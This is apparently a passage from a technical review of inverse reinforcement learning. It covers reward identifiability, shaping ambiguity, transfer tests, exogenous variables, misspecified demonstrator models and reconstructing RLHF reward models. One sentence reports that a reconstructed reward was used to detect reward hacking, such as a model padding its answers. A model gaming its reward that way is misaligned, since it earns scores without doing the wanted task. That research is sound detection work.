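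Once "stay" and "move" swap effects, every action that the log-probability reward favours leads to A. With coverage limited to the new transitions, the three distances agree again, each at its maximum value (1 for EPIC and DARD, 2 for STARC).

### The transfer test

A transfer test directly measures the consequences of using the recovered reward in place of the true one. The tester changes the transition probabilities, trains a new policy on the recovered reward, and scores that policy with the true reward.

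After the swap, a soft-optimal agent trained on the log-probability reward heads for A with probability 0.622, while one trained on the true reward heads for B with the same probability. Starting from A, the first agent earns a total discounted reward of 0.378 and the second earns 0.622, not counting the entropy bonus. Choosing at random earns 0.5, which is more than the agent trained on the recovered reward earns.

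The table gives the main scores for all three wrong rewards, assuming that they pay for actions and not for destinations.

| Score | Log-probability | Journey | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy match in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inverse learning error in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STARC distance in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square error without the constant | 0.56 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
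| Correlation with the true reward | 0 | −0.71 | −0.85 |
| STARC distance after the swap | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of heading for B after the swap (true reward: 0.622) | 0.378 | 0.182 | 0.011 |

The result of a transfer test depends on which environments it includes, so a claim that a reward transfers is incomplete unless it specifies them. Zhang and colleagues, restating a definition from Fu and colleagues, call a recovered reward "disentangled" with respect to a set of transition probabilities if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every member of the set.

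Small changes to the dynamics may not reveal that a recovered reward transfers badly. Suppose each action in the two-state problem has its swapped effect with probability $q$ and its usual effect otherwise. For any $q$ below one half, the best actions stay the same, and an agent that maximises the log-probability reward still picks them. Above one half, it always picks the worst action. A test that used only values of $q$ up to 0.4 would therefore show perfect transfer.

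*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction in theory. It gives a condition under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to small changes in the transition probabilities. Its condition for transfer to any transition probabilities requires at least two experts in sufficiently different environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward can also transfer to a limited set of environments without being identifiable.

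The new environments should also test how the learned reward ranks the less attractive states. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that puts C above B. The agent behaves correctly as long as it can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst state. A tester can check for such errors by blocking the best states in some of the new environments.

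Published tests use from one to 1,000 new environments. *f-IRL* (2020), for example, learns a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then retrains the robot on that reward with two legs disabled. With many environments, the tester can report the average loss, as Yao and colleagues do, or the worst loss, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does. The average shows how a reward usually performs, while the worst case is more likely to expose a remaining ambiguity.

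Raw losses can also look deceptively small. In a dense random problem with many states, all policies earn nearly the same, so even a useless reward loses little. A better measure is

$$\frac{J(\pi^*_R)-J(\pi^*_{\hat R})}{J(\pi^*_R)-J(\pi_{\text{random}})},$$

which is 0 for a perfect reward and 1 for one that does no better than choosing at random. For a maximiser in the swapped two-state problem it is 2, because always heading for A is as far below random behaviour as always heading for B is above it.

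In larger problems, a poor transfer score may come from the training algorithm rather than the recovered reward. In the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, a policy trained on the true reward scored −6.59 in the changed maze, worse than the −5.04 scored by a policy trained on a learned reward. *f-IRL* compares its results with published figures for AIRL because its own runs of AIRL did not match them. Small random MDPs avoid this source of error because each new problem can be solved exactly.

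The tester should also train the new policy from scratch, because a policy trained alongside the reward can score well even when new policies trained on the finished reward do badly. In the original maze, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored about −5, almost as well as an expert, but new policies trained on the finished rewards scored between −27 and −31.

### Choosing a score that matches the remaining ambiguity

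A fair score penalizes every difference between the recovered and true rewards except those that, in theory, the data cannot reveal. For a state-action reward and one soft-optimal demonstrator, the exceptions are differences due to potential shaping. EPIC, DARD and STARC also ignore errors of scale, which a method could avoid if it knew the demonstrator's temperature.

A simple alternative is to find the shaping that brings the recovered reward closest to the true one, and to measure the error that remains:

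$$\min_w\sqrt{\frac{1}{|S||A|}\sum_{s,a}\Big[\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)-w(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,w(s')\Big]^2}.$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with one unknown per state. All three wrong rewards in the table score 0. A reward of 10 in B instead of 1 scores about 2.0, although EPIC, DARD and STARC all give it 0. Gleave and colleagues tried a related distance that also allows rescaling, and found it slow and inaccurate in continuous problems, where they had to approximate the minimum. With ten states, least squares finds the minimum exactly and almost instantly.

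| What the method receives | What stays undetermined | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| One soft-optimal policy, state-action reward | One number per state | Error after the best-fitting shaping |
| One soft-optimal policy, state-only reward, rank condition holds | A constant | Error after subtracting the means |
| Two soft-optimal policies, state-action reward, rank condition holds | A constant | Error after subtracting the means |
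| Either of the last two, but with an unknown temperature | A constant and a positive factor | Correlation |
| A maximiser's policy | Any reward that satisfies a set of inequalities | Value loss, or whether the reward satisfies the inequalities |

If the reward is a sum of known features and the features fix its level, the tester shouldn't subtract anything.

A stricter score is often worth reporting as well. With a single demonstrator and a state-action reward, a successful search gives an error near 0 after accounting for the best-fitting shaping, but the error may be large after subtracting only the means. The first error shows that the algorithm worked, and the second measures how far the recovered reward still is from the true one. If the reward will be used in other environments, a transfer test there shows how much that difference matters.

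Some methods return a rule that generates every reward consistent with the data, so the tester has to score the whole rule. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) compares the rewards that the true and estimated rules produce from the same free parameters. It proves that an earlier measure can give two problems a distance of 0 when the distance between their rules is 1. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the free parameters are the values $v(s)$ in Cao and colleagues' formula. A tester can put the same $v$ into the true and estimated versions and compare the resulting rewards, which differ only because of errors in the estimated policy and transition probabilities.

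## What success in random environments leaves open about structured and larger ones

Dense random problems are an easy test of whether a method recovers the reward, because every action changes the chance of reaching every state, so the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward in every state. Real environments usually contain something the demonstrator cannot influence, such as the weather, and the demonstrator's behaviour gives no information about the reward it receives from rain.

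### Why dense random problems almost always pass

In a problem with two states, A and B, and two actions, a soft-optimal policy determines a state-only reward unless both actions have exactly the same chance of leading to B from A, and the same chance of leading to B from B. Transition probabilities drawn independently from a continuous range are equal with probability zero, so in a random problem of this size the policy determines the reward with probability one.

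The argument extends to any number of states. The matrix $D$ stacks the differences between the actions' transition matrices. Its rank is below $|S|-1$ only if every square submatrix with $|S|-1$ rows has determinant zero. Each determinant is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. So if one choice of transition probabilities gives $D$ the required rank, almost every choice does.

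There is such an example for any number of states. Let one action leave the state unchanged, and let another lead to every state with equal probability. If $Dw=0$, then $w(s)$ in each state must equal the average over all states, so $w$ is constant and the rank is $|S|-1$. The same reasoning covers two demonstrators and a state-action reward if the two actions swap effects between the two environments. This is why all 100 random problems drawn for *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had the required rank, and why a lower rank would have pointed to a programming mistake.

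Garnets are different because they set many probabilities to exactly zero. There are finitely many patterns of zeros, each with positive probability, and under some of them every choice of the remaining probabilities fails. In the smallest case, with two states, two actions and one next state per action, both actions have the same destination in both states a quarter of the time.

Whether a result holds with probability one also depends on how the tester draws the problems. Real environments, such as road networks, contain exact equalities that a dense random draw, such as one from a Dirichlet distribution, never produces. For example, the chance of rain is the same whether a commuter turns left or right.

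### Common structures that hide part of the reward

The simplest case is when actions have the same effect. With two actions, $D$ has one row per state, and that row is all zeros if both actions do the same thing there. Two such states are enough to make the test fail, and adding actions helps only if their effects differ. At every step between stations, for example, nothing a train passenger does changes where the train goes next.

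Some states may also be unlinked, like home and work for the agent that alternated between them. The same happens when an airline passenger picks a seat at check-in, if check-in always leads onto the plane and is the only way to board. An observer can learn which seat she prefers and how much she values the whole trip, but not how much of that value comes from flying. Cao and colleagues show that some states are unlinked exactly when every step from one group of states leads to a second group that the agent can reach only from the first.

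They also show that the reward is ambiguous if the agent visits groups of states in a fixed rotation. Any environment whose state includes the hour of the day has 24 such groups. The potential can take a different value in each hour, which leaves 23 free numbers besides the constant. Because the agent cannot change when morning comes, we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it prefers mornings to evenings.

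### Adding weather to the two-state problem

Suppose that every step in the two-state problem is either sunny or rainy, and that the next step has the same weather with probability 0.8, whatever the agent does. There are now four states: A in sun, B in sun, A in rain and B in rain. In that order,

$$D=T_{\text{move}}-T_{\text{stay}}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.8&0.8&-0.2&0.2\\0.8&-0.8&0.2&-0.2\\-0.2&0.2&-0.8&0.8\\0.2&-0.2&0.8&-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

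The second row is −1 times the first, and the fourth is −1 times the third, so the rank is 2. Four states require a rank of 3.

The missing fact is how the weather itself affects the reward. Multiplying $D$ by a list with one number for both sunny states and another for both rainy states gives zero, so the potential can depend on the weather. Shaping with such a potential changes the reward by an amount that also depends only on the weather, and the right potential can produce any change of this kind. If being in B is worth 1 more than being in A, the demonstrator heads for B with probability 0.622 whether each rainy step also brings a reward of 10, a penalty of 10 or nothing.

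The observer can still find out how the demonstrator's preference between A and B varies with the weather. Suppose B is worth 1 more than A in sun and 1 less in rain. On a sunny step, the next step will be sunny with probability 0.8, so heading for B has an expected advantage of $0.8-0.2=0.6$, or 0.3 after discounting. The demonstrator then heads for B 57% of the time on sunny steps and 43% of the time on rainy ones. The observer can use these percentages to write two equations and solve them for the preferences in sun and in rain.

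This works because the current weather helps predict the next, so the transition matrix for the weather is invertible. If sun and rain were equally likely at every step, the demonstrator would head for B half the time in any weather, as if it had no preference. The rank of $D$ would fall to 1, and the observer could learn only the average of the two preferences.

### More demonstrators do not help with an exogenous variable

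The weather here is an exogenous variable, a part of the state whose next value depends only on its current value. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, the reward cannot be identified up to a constant, however many demonstrators are observed. A reward for the weather adds the same amount to the value of every action, whatever the discount factor and the weather's transition probabilities. This holds for state-only and state-action rewards, even if the weather affects everything else in the environment.

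Exogenous variables are common in practice. Rolland and colleagues mention customer demand in inventory control and price movements in the stock market, and they tested two examples numerically.

The first example is a windy version of the 100-square grid. The state records the agent's square and which of four directions the wind is blowing in, making 400 states. The wind pushes the agent one extra square at each step. Each demonstrator faced a different distribution of wind directions. Adding demonstrators reduced the ambiguity until there were four, but further ones made no difference, and the reward was never identified.

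Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions. This is plausible, because the wind at one step does not help predict the wind at the next. One demonstrator's choices therefore depend only on an average over wind directions, and another demonstrator reveals a different average. Any distribution over four directions is a weighted sum of four sufficiently different ones (some weights may be negative), so a fifth demonstrator adds no information.

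Their second example is a standard model, described by the economists Ilya Strebulaev and Toni Whited, of a firm deciding how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity. Investment adds to capital, some of which wears out each period, while productivity drifts at random whatever the firm does. Capital and productivity each have 20 levels, which makes 400 states, and the firm chooses among 20 investment rates. Rolland and colleagues observed two firms with the same reward, one facing productivity shocks twice as large as the other's.

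The matrix for the two firms had a rank of 552, but identification requires 799. That leaves 248 free numbers, including the constant. The exogenous variable alone accounts for 20 of them, one for each productivity level. The other 228 remain because the two environments differ only in the size of the shocks, and capital responds to investment in the same way in both.

Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, the capital left after wear, and investment) made it identifiable. The rank then rose to 803, the highest possible for 800 values and three weights, and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly.

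Most of the missing information came from assuming that the reward depends only on three features. Productivity enters these features only through sales, where it is multiplied by a power of the firm's capital. If a firm valued high productivity for its own sake, no combination of the features could represent its reward, and its behaviour would not reveal the mistake. An accountant may have good reason to think that a firm cares only about these three things, but such a short list is harder to justify for a person.

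### When an unidentified reward is still good enough

A reward can be ambiguous and still give the right behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this. Let $A_{12}$ be the matrix for two demonstrators, and let $A_{123}$ be the larger matrix that also includes the new environment. Every reward that fits the two demonstrators leads to the optimal policy in the new environment if and only if

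$$\operatorname{rank}A_{123}=\operatorname{rank}A_{12}+|S| .$$

The new environment adds $|S|$ unknowns, which are the values of its states. If the rank rises by exactly $|S|$, the new equations only determine these values. Observing a third demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward further, so all the rewards that fit both demonstrators must agree about what to do there. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits both demonstrators leads to a worse policy in the new environment. To check the condition, the tester needs the new transition probabilities, but not the reward or a demonstration in the new environment.

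Both examples passed. In the windy grid, four demonstrators were enough for any new distribution of wind directions, and a policy trained on the wrong reward matched the policy trained on the true one. In the investment model, the condition held for a third environment with shocks 15 times as large as the larger shocks in the first two, even though the rank was 247 below what identification requires.

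Rolland and colleagues also ask when two demonstrators with different discount factors are enough to predict the behaviour of a third in the same environment. One sufficient condition is that some action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after any other action has the same effect. An action that reliably leaves the state unchanged commutes with every other action, so any environment where the agent can stand still meets this condition. The three-state problem used earlier as a counterexample to the linked-states condition has no commuting actions, and a reward that fits two discount factors in that problem can give the wrong policy for a third.

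The guarantee covers only the environment that the tester checked. In the weather example, a recovered reward that wrongly adds 3 for every rainy step works in any climate, as long as the agent cannot influence the weather. The error appears as soon as the agent gains some control over something the demonstrator could not affect. If the agent moves to a region where it always rains in A and is always sunny in B, it can choose its weather by choosing where to go. Under the recovered reward, being in A is then worth 3 and being in B is worth 1, so an agent trained on this reward heads for B only 27% of the time, compared with 62% under the true reward.

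Demonstrations, however many there are, contain no information about what a human would want done about things the human had to accept. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to give the recovered reward to a more capable agent, because that agent may be able to change those things.

### Tests with known rewards in larger systems

In larger systems, a tester usually cannot calculate the demonstrator's exact policy or the rank of the transition matrices. But the basic test still works if the demonstrator is trained on a known reward.

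Fu and colleagues followed their test on random problems with two transfer tests in simulated physical environments. In a small maze, the demonstrator had to pass a wall on the left to reach its goal, and the maze was then changed so that the opening was on the right. Only a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal in the changed maze. The state-action rewards encouraged the new policy to take the old, now blocked path.

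The other test used a four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs, then trained a new policy on the recovered reward. With the state-only reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that nobody had demonstrated. Policies copied from the original robot did not move the disabled one forward at all.

| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
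|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Training on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on an earlier adversarial method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Copying the original robot's policy | −58.8 |

In AIRL's transfer tests, the robot scored only 41% of what it scored when trained on the true reward. That is too low to fit Fu and colleagues' description of the transfer results as optimal or near-optimal. The recovered reward clearly encouraged forward movement, but the score does not show whether the gap came from errors in that reward or from the training of the new policy.

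Restricting the reward to states makes it identifiable in theory, but can also make it harder to fit the behaviour. On an ordinary imitation task with a running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only reward, while the demonstrator scored 1,811.

Later methods were easier to train but did not remove the ambiguity. In 2021, Garg and colleagues reported a high correlation between the rewards their method recovered and the true rewards. They offer several penalties for the method, which keep the reward within a range, make it vary smoothly or keep its squared values small. All of these worked very well in their experiments, so good imitation is no reason to prefer the reward from one penalty over another.

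The free number per state also appears in a recent method for robot tasks. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, this policy shows in which direction a small change to an action would increase its value. From these directions the method reconstructs the action values, except for an unknown offset in each state. It estimates the offsets separately and then calculates the reward.

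Chen and colleagues report that their method matches or beats earlier ones at recovering rewards in four sets of tasks, including a simulated kitchen and a robot hand turning a pen, and usually trains two to three times as fast. The offsets play the same role as $v(s)$ in Cao and colleagues' theorem, so a single demonstrator's policy cannot determine them. Chen and colleagues set the reward to zero once a task has ended, which fixes the overall constant but not the offsets in other states. The recovered rewards may still be close to the true ones in these tasks if the rule for choosing offsets suits them, but it might not suit another task.

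### Reconstructing the reward of a language model

Testers can also hide the reward used to train a language model and try to recover it. Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) treated five existing reward models as the true rewards. They used each one to fine-tune a language model with seven billion parameters, then tried to reconstruct the reward model from how the language model's answers changed.

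If fine-tuning works perfectly, the new model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_E(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is a kind of temperature. The method takes one answer from the fine-tuned model and four from the original, all to the same prompt, and trains a network to pick out the fine-tuned model's answer. The network's scores then estimate $R/\beta$.

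To test the result, Beigi and colleagues compared the reconstructed scores with those of the true reward model. They also fine-tuned the original model again, this time on the reconstructed reward, and had GPT-4 judge answers from the two fine-tuned models side by side. A 50% win rate meant that neither model was better.

| True reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Win rate after retraining |
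|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

These are good results for a method without access to the true reward. The correlation of 0.89 in the paper's abstract is the highest of the five, but the reconstructed reward still ranks about one in seven pairs of answers in the wrong order.

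The problem is easier than most MDPs in one respect, because each answer counts as a single action with no later consequences. The method therefore does not have to separate immediate reward from future value. The only ambiguity that Beigi and colleagues find in theory is a constant for each prompt, and the model cannot choose its prompts. A fair score should therefore compare answers to the same prompt, because a correlation across all prompts would also reflect differences between these constants.

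The rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 prompts to 0.89 with 50,000, but stayed at 0.89 with 100,000. A larger network did not raise it either. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the correlation is limited by how much information the two models' answers contain. Another possible cause is that fine-tuning does not produce exactly the policy in the formula, in which case even a perfect reconstruction of $R$ from the fine-tuned policy would be slightly wrong.

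Retraining on the reconstructed reward gave almost the same behaviour as the original fine-tuning, but it used the same starting model and settings, so it tests imitation more than transfer. In one comparison, fine-tuning on the true reward raised the average true score from 2.15 to 4.55, and retraining raised it to 4.41. A method that copied the fine-tuned model without learning a separate reward reached 4.52. The advantage of the reconstructed reward is that people can inspect it. Beigi and colleagues used it to look for reward hacking, where a model gets high scores through tricks such as padding its answers, and they state that this does not require recovering the exact reward.

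### What random problems are still good for

Random MDPs are useful for finding mistakes. If the problem passes the rank test and the method receives the exact policy, a wrong answer must come from the method or the program. In a robot simulation, a wrong answer has many more possible causes.

Random problems are also good for refuting general claims. Cao and colleagues needed only one, with ten states, to show that a reward can reproduce a policy almost perfectly and still be wrong. Because dense random problems are an easy case, a failure there is hard to blame on an unusual environment. A success is much weaker evidence, even when repeated on 100 problems, because they all come from a distribution that leaves out exogenous variables and fixed rotations.

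A tester can easily add such structure to random problems. For an exogenous variable with $m$ values, the tester draws a random $m\times m$ transition matrix. Then, for each of those values and each action, the tester draws a random transition matrix over $n$ ordinary states. The probability of a combined step is the product of the two transition probabilities. With continuous draws and at least two actions, $D$ has rank $mn-m$ with probability one, so a single demonstrator leaves exactly one number in a state-only reward undetermined for each value of the exogenous variable.

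The tester should also change the score by subtracting from each reward a separate mean for each value of the exogenous variable. Subtracting one overall mean would penalise the method for differences that no method could detect. With the separate means removed, a sound method should have an error near zero. The demonstrations contain no information about those means, so the method's estimates of them should vary with the starting point or with whatever penalty it uses, and no method should report them with confidence.

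## When the demonstrator does not choose as the method assumes

In the usual test, the tester generates behaviour with the soft-optimal formula, and the method inverts the same formula to find the reward. Nobody knows the right formula for human behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human data differ observably from what the standard models produce. The usual test therefore leaves out what is probably the hardest part of learning from people: working out how they get from what they want to what they do.

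### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for the rule that turns a reward into a policy. An observer who doesn't know the planner has to infer it together with the reward, from nothing but the policy. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state problem always heads for B. Every row of this table explains its behaviour perfectly:

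| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead and maximises reward | 1 for each step that begins in B |
| Plans ahead and minimises reward | −1 for each step that begins in B |
| Maximises immediate reward only | 1 for each action that heads for B |
| Minimises immediate reward only | −1 for each action that heads for B |
| Heads for B whatever the reward is | Anything |

Every reward is compatible with every policy, because a planner may ignore the reward. Observing the demonstrator in more environments can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it does not resolve the ambiguity between planners and rewards. In every environment, an agent that minimises the negative of a reward acts the same as one that maximises the reward.

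When many explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns the simplest pair that produces the observed policy into the policy itself. Another short instruction turns the policy into a reward of 1 for each observed action, with a planner that maximises immediate reward. This empty explanation is at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. Reversing the reward also adds very little complexity, because it takes only one minus sign in the reward and another in the planner.

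The argument assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the empty ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of the human planner would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible for people but not for simulated demonstrators, whose planners take a few lines of code. The problem of opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture.

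### Normative assumptions and learned biases

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person is going wrong, so they must share some of them.

The weak assumption that a demonstrator does better than chance by its own reward rules out the two rows of the table in which the demonstrator is a minimiser, but not the planner that maximises immediate reward. The soft-optimal model is a much stronger normative assumption, and in the usual test the tester makes it true.

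Another reply is to learn the planner from data. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. That works if the demonstrator's bias is one of those the method models. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases without specifying them in advance, using a planner with many adjustable parameters. One version assumed that the learner can first study the demonstrator on tasks whose rewards it knows. Another assumed that the demonstrator is close to noisily rational, so the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try.

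Tasks with known rewards rule out the reversed explanation. An observer who knows that B is worth 1 and sees the demonstrator head for B can tell that the demonstrator is not minimising reward. But this helps with other tasks only if the demonstrator makes the same kind of mistake there. Starting the search from a rational planner is a weaker safeguard, because the reversed pair fits the demonstrations equally well and the search avoids it only by staying near its starting point.

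### A wrong temperature changes only the scale

Some errors in the assumed planner do no harm. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state problem has a temperature of 2, but the method assumes 1. Heading for B is still worth 0.5 more than heading for A, so the log odds are 0.5/2 = 0.25 and the demonstrator heads for B with probability 0.562. At the assumed temperature of 1, log odds of 0.25 imply a value difference of 0.25. The method therefore returns a reward difference of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1, which still favors B.

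The recovered reward is half the true one, so it ranks all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong temperature always preserves the ranking, and that it is the only error in the soft-optimal model that does.

However, the temperature must be the same in every state. If the demonstrator had a temperature of 1 in A and 2 in B, its log odds of heading for B would be twice as high in A as in B. No state-only reward fits this difference, and a method that allows state-action rewards would represent the carelessness as a preference.

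Errors can arise even when the demonstrator differs only slightly from the soft-optimal model. A Boltzmann-rational agent uses the same choice formula, but it calculates values as if it would choose perfectly from the next step on. It therefore gives no extra value to a state with many equally good options, whereas a soft-optimal agent expects an entropy bonus there. A method that assumes soft-optimality infers too low a reward for such a state. When the reward depends only on the state and can be determined from the policy, the error can be as large as $\lambda\log|A|$, which is 1.6 for five actions at temperature 1. In the two-state problem, the error is the same in both states, so it has no effect.

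If the recovered reward only has to give the right optimal policy, the Boltzmann model can be wrong in many more ways without causing harm. Skalse and Abate show that it is safe to use for any demonstrator that takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often, such as an agent that acts at random one time in ten. They find no error that is guaranteed to be harmless in the model of a strict maximiser.

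### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the errors can become. They use a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is about 0.5 for unrelated rewards. If the method assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5 in any environment where actions matter.

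They explain this with a three-state example that works like a loan. Suppose a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 can receive 90 now if it pays 100 at the next step. The loan is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0 to the demonstrator, so it accepts half the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 can explain the same behaviour with a payment of 890 now and a cost of 1,000 at the next step, because 890 − 0.89 × 1,000 is also 0. At the true discount factor, that reward makes the loan worth −10, and an agent trained on that reward would almost never accept.

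The observer could also have explained the behaviour with two rewards of zero, which would have caused no error. The theorem describes the worst case, and Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards may avoid it.

A state-only reward that passes the rank test is one such restriction. The policy then determines the discount factor times the differences in value. If the true discount factor is $\gamma$ and the method assumes $\gamma'$, the values come out multiplied by $\gamma/\gamma'$. Up to a constant, the recovered reward is

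$$r'(s)=r(s)+\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma'}-1\Big)V(s).$$

The error in the recovered reward shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator's is 0.9 and the method assumes 0.95, the error is about 5% of the value function. In a dense problem with 100 states, values vary about as much as rewards, so the error is small compared with the rewards. In an environment where states change slowly, values can vary up to ten times as much as rewards, and the error can reach half the range of the rewards. The recovered reward still reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly.

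Skalse and Abate prove a similar worst-case result for wrong transition probabilities, using rewards that depend on the next state. In their example, when an agent on a slippery grid tries to move right, it goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. On a grid without slipping, however, the agent would seek the move straight right under the first reward and avoid it under the second. The usual test excludes rewards that depend on the next state, but potential shaping causes a similar problem with state-action rewards.

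They also show that small, unexplained quirks in behaviour can cause large errors. The two-state demonstrator heads for B 50.125% of the time if B is worth 0.01 more than A, and 49.875% of the time if A is worth 0.01 more. A quirk that shifts its choices by a quarter of a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Such weak preferences may be rare, but setting a minimum size for the reward does not rule them out, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping.

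### Assuming a shorter horizon on purpose

A wrong discount factor can sometimes help. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that methods often imitate an expert better from limited data if they assume a smaller discount factor than the expert's. Their theorem bounds how much value the learned policy loses. If $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the assumed horizon, $h_0$ the true one and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, their bound is equivalent to

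$$2R_{\max}h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S||\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}}+R_{\max}(h_0-h).$$

Here $N$ is the number of observed choices, $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that some candidate reward makes optimal, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The first term is the error from limited data and grows with the horizon. The second is the error from planning less far ahead than the expert.

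Xu and colleagues attribute the first effect to overfitting, because a longer horizon allows more distinct policies. That can happen when the reward is a sum of a few features. But with a separate reward for every state and action, any deterministic policy can be optimal at any discount factor, since a reward of 1 for each of its actions makes it so. The bound then still favours a shorter horizon, but only because of the factor $h^2$.

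For ten states, five actions, a true discount factor of 0.95 and 95% confidence, the bound is lowest at an assumed discount factor of 0.59 with 1,000 observed choices and 0.87 with 10,000. Above about 66,000 choices, the true discount factor gives the lowest bound. But the bound is very loose. With 1,000 choices and rewards of at most 1, it guarantees only that the loss is below 18.8, and no policy can lose more than 20. A user also wouldn't know the true discount factor, so Xu and colleagues choose the assumed one by cross-validation, testing each candidate on demonstrations that the method has not used. Their experiments on four tasks support the approach.

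They score the learned policy by its value under the true reward, not by how close the learned reward is to the true one. The policy's value can rise even as the learned reward gets further from the true reward. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with a state-only reward, assuming a discount factor of 0.59 instead of 0.95 adds about 60% of the value function to the recovered reward, even with perfect data. Building future value into the reward can help a short-sighted planner in the same environment, but that value may be wrong in a new one. A tester who wants the true reward should not choose the discount factor by the learned policy's value.

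### A demonstrator with wrong beliefs

A demonstrator may also misunderstand its environment. Suppose the two-state demonstrator believes that each action reaches its intended destination with probability $p$, when in fact it always does. Heading for B then seems worth $0.5(2p-1)$ more than heading for A. A method that assumes correct beliefs returns a reward difference of $2p-1$ instead of the true difference of 1.

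At $p=0.75$ the demonstrator heads for B with probability 0.562, the same as the demonstrator with a temperature of 2, so an observer of this problem cannot tell pessimism from carelessness. If $p$ is below one half, the recovered reward has the wrong sign, because the demonstrator keeps heading for A, thinking that is the way to B, and the method assigns A the higher reward.

The 2026 review by Rawat and Rust treats the demonstrator's beliefs as something an observer must infer. With ten states and five actions, the policy already provides ten fewer numbers than are needed to determine the rewards. The demonstrator's beliefs add 450 unknown transition probabilities, and the discount factor adds one more unknown. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption.

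An assumption about how the demonstrator chooses can enter a method unnoticed. For example, readers of serial fiction decide whether to go on to the next episode, but nobody knows exactly what they expect from it. Some methods avoid modelling these expectations by learning directly from the episodes that followed, which assumes that readers expect what usually happens.

An observer who knows the reward can use the demonstrator's choices to infer its beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the study could infer how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning. In the two-state problem, a tester who knows the true reward and temperature can infer from a probability of 0.562 that the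 demonstrator believes its actions work 75% of the time.

### A demonstrator that changes its mind

The discounting so far has been exponential, so each further step reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$, which falls quickly at first and then slowly.

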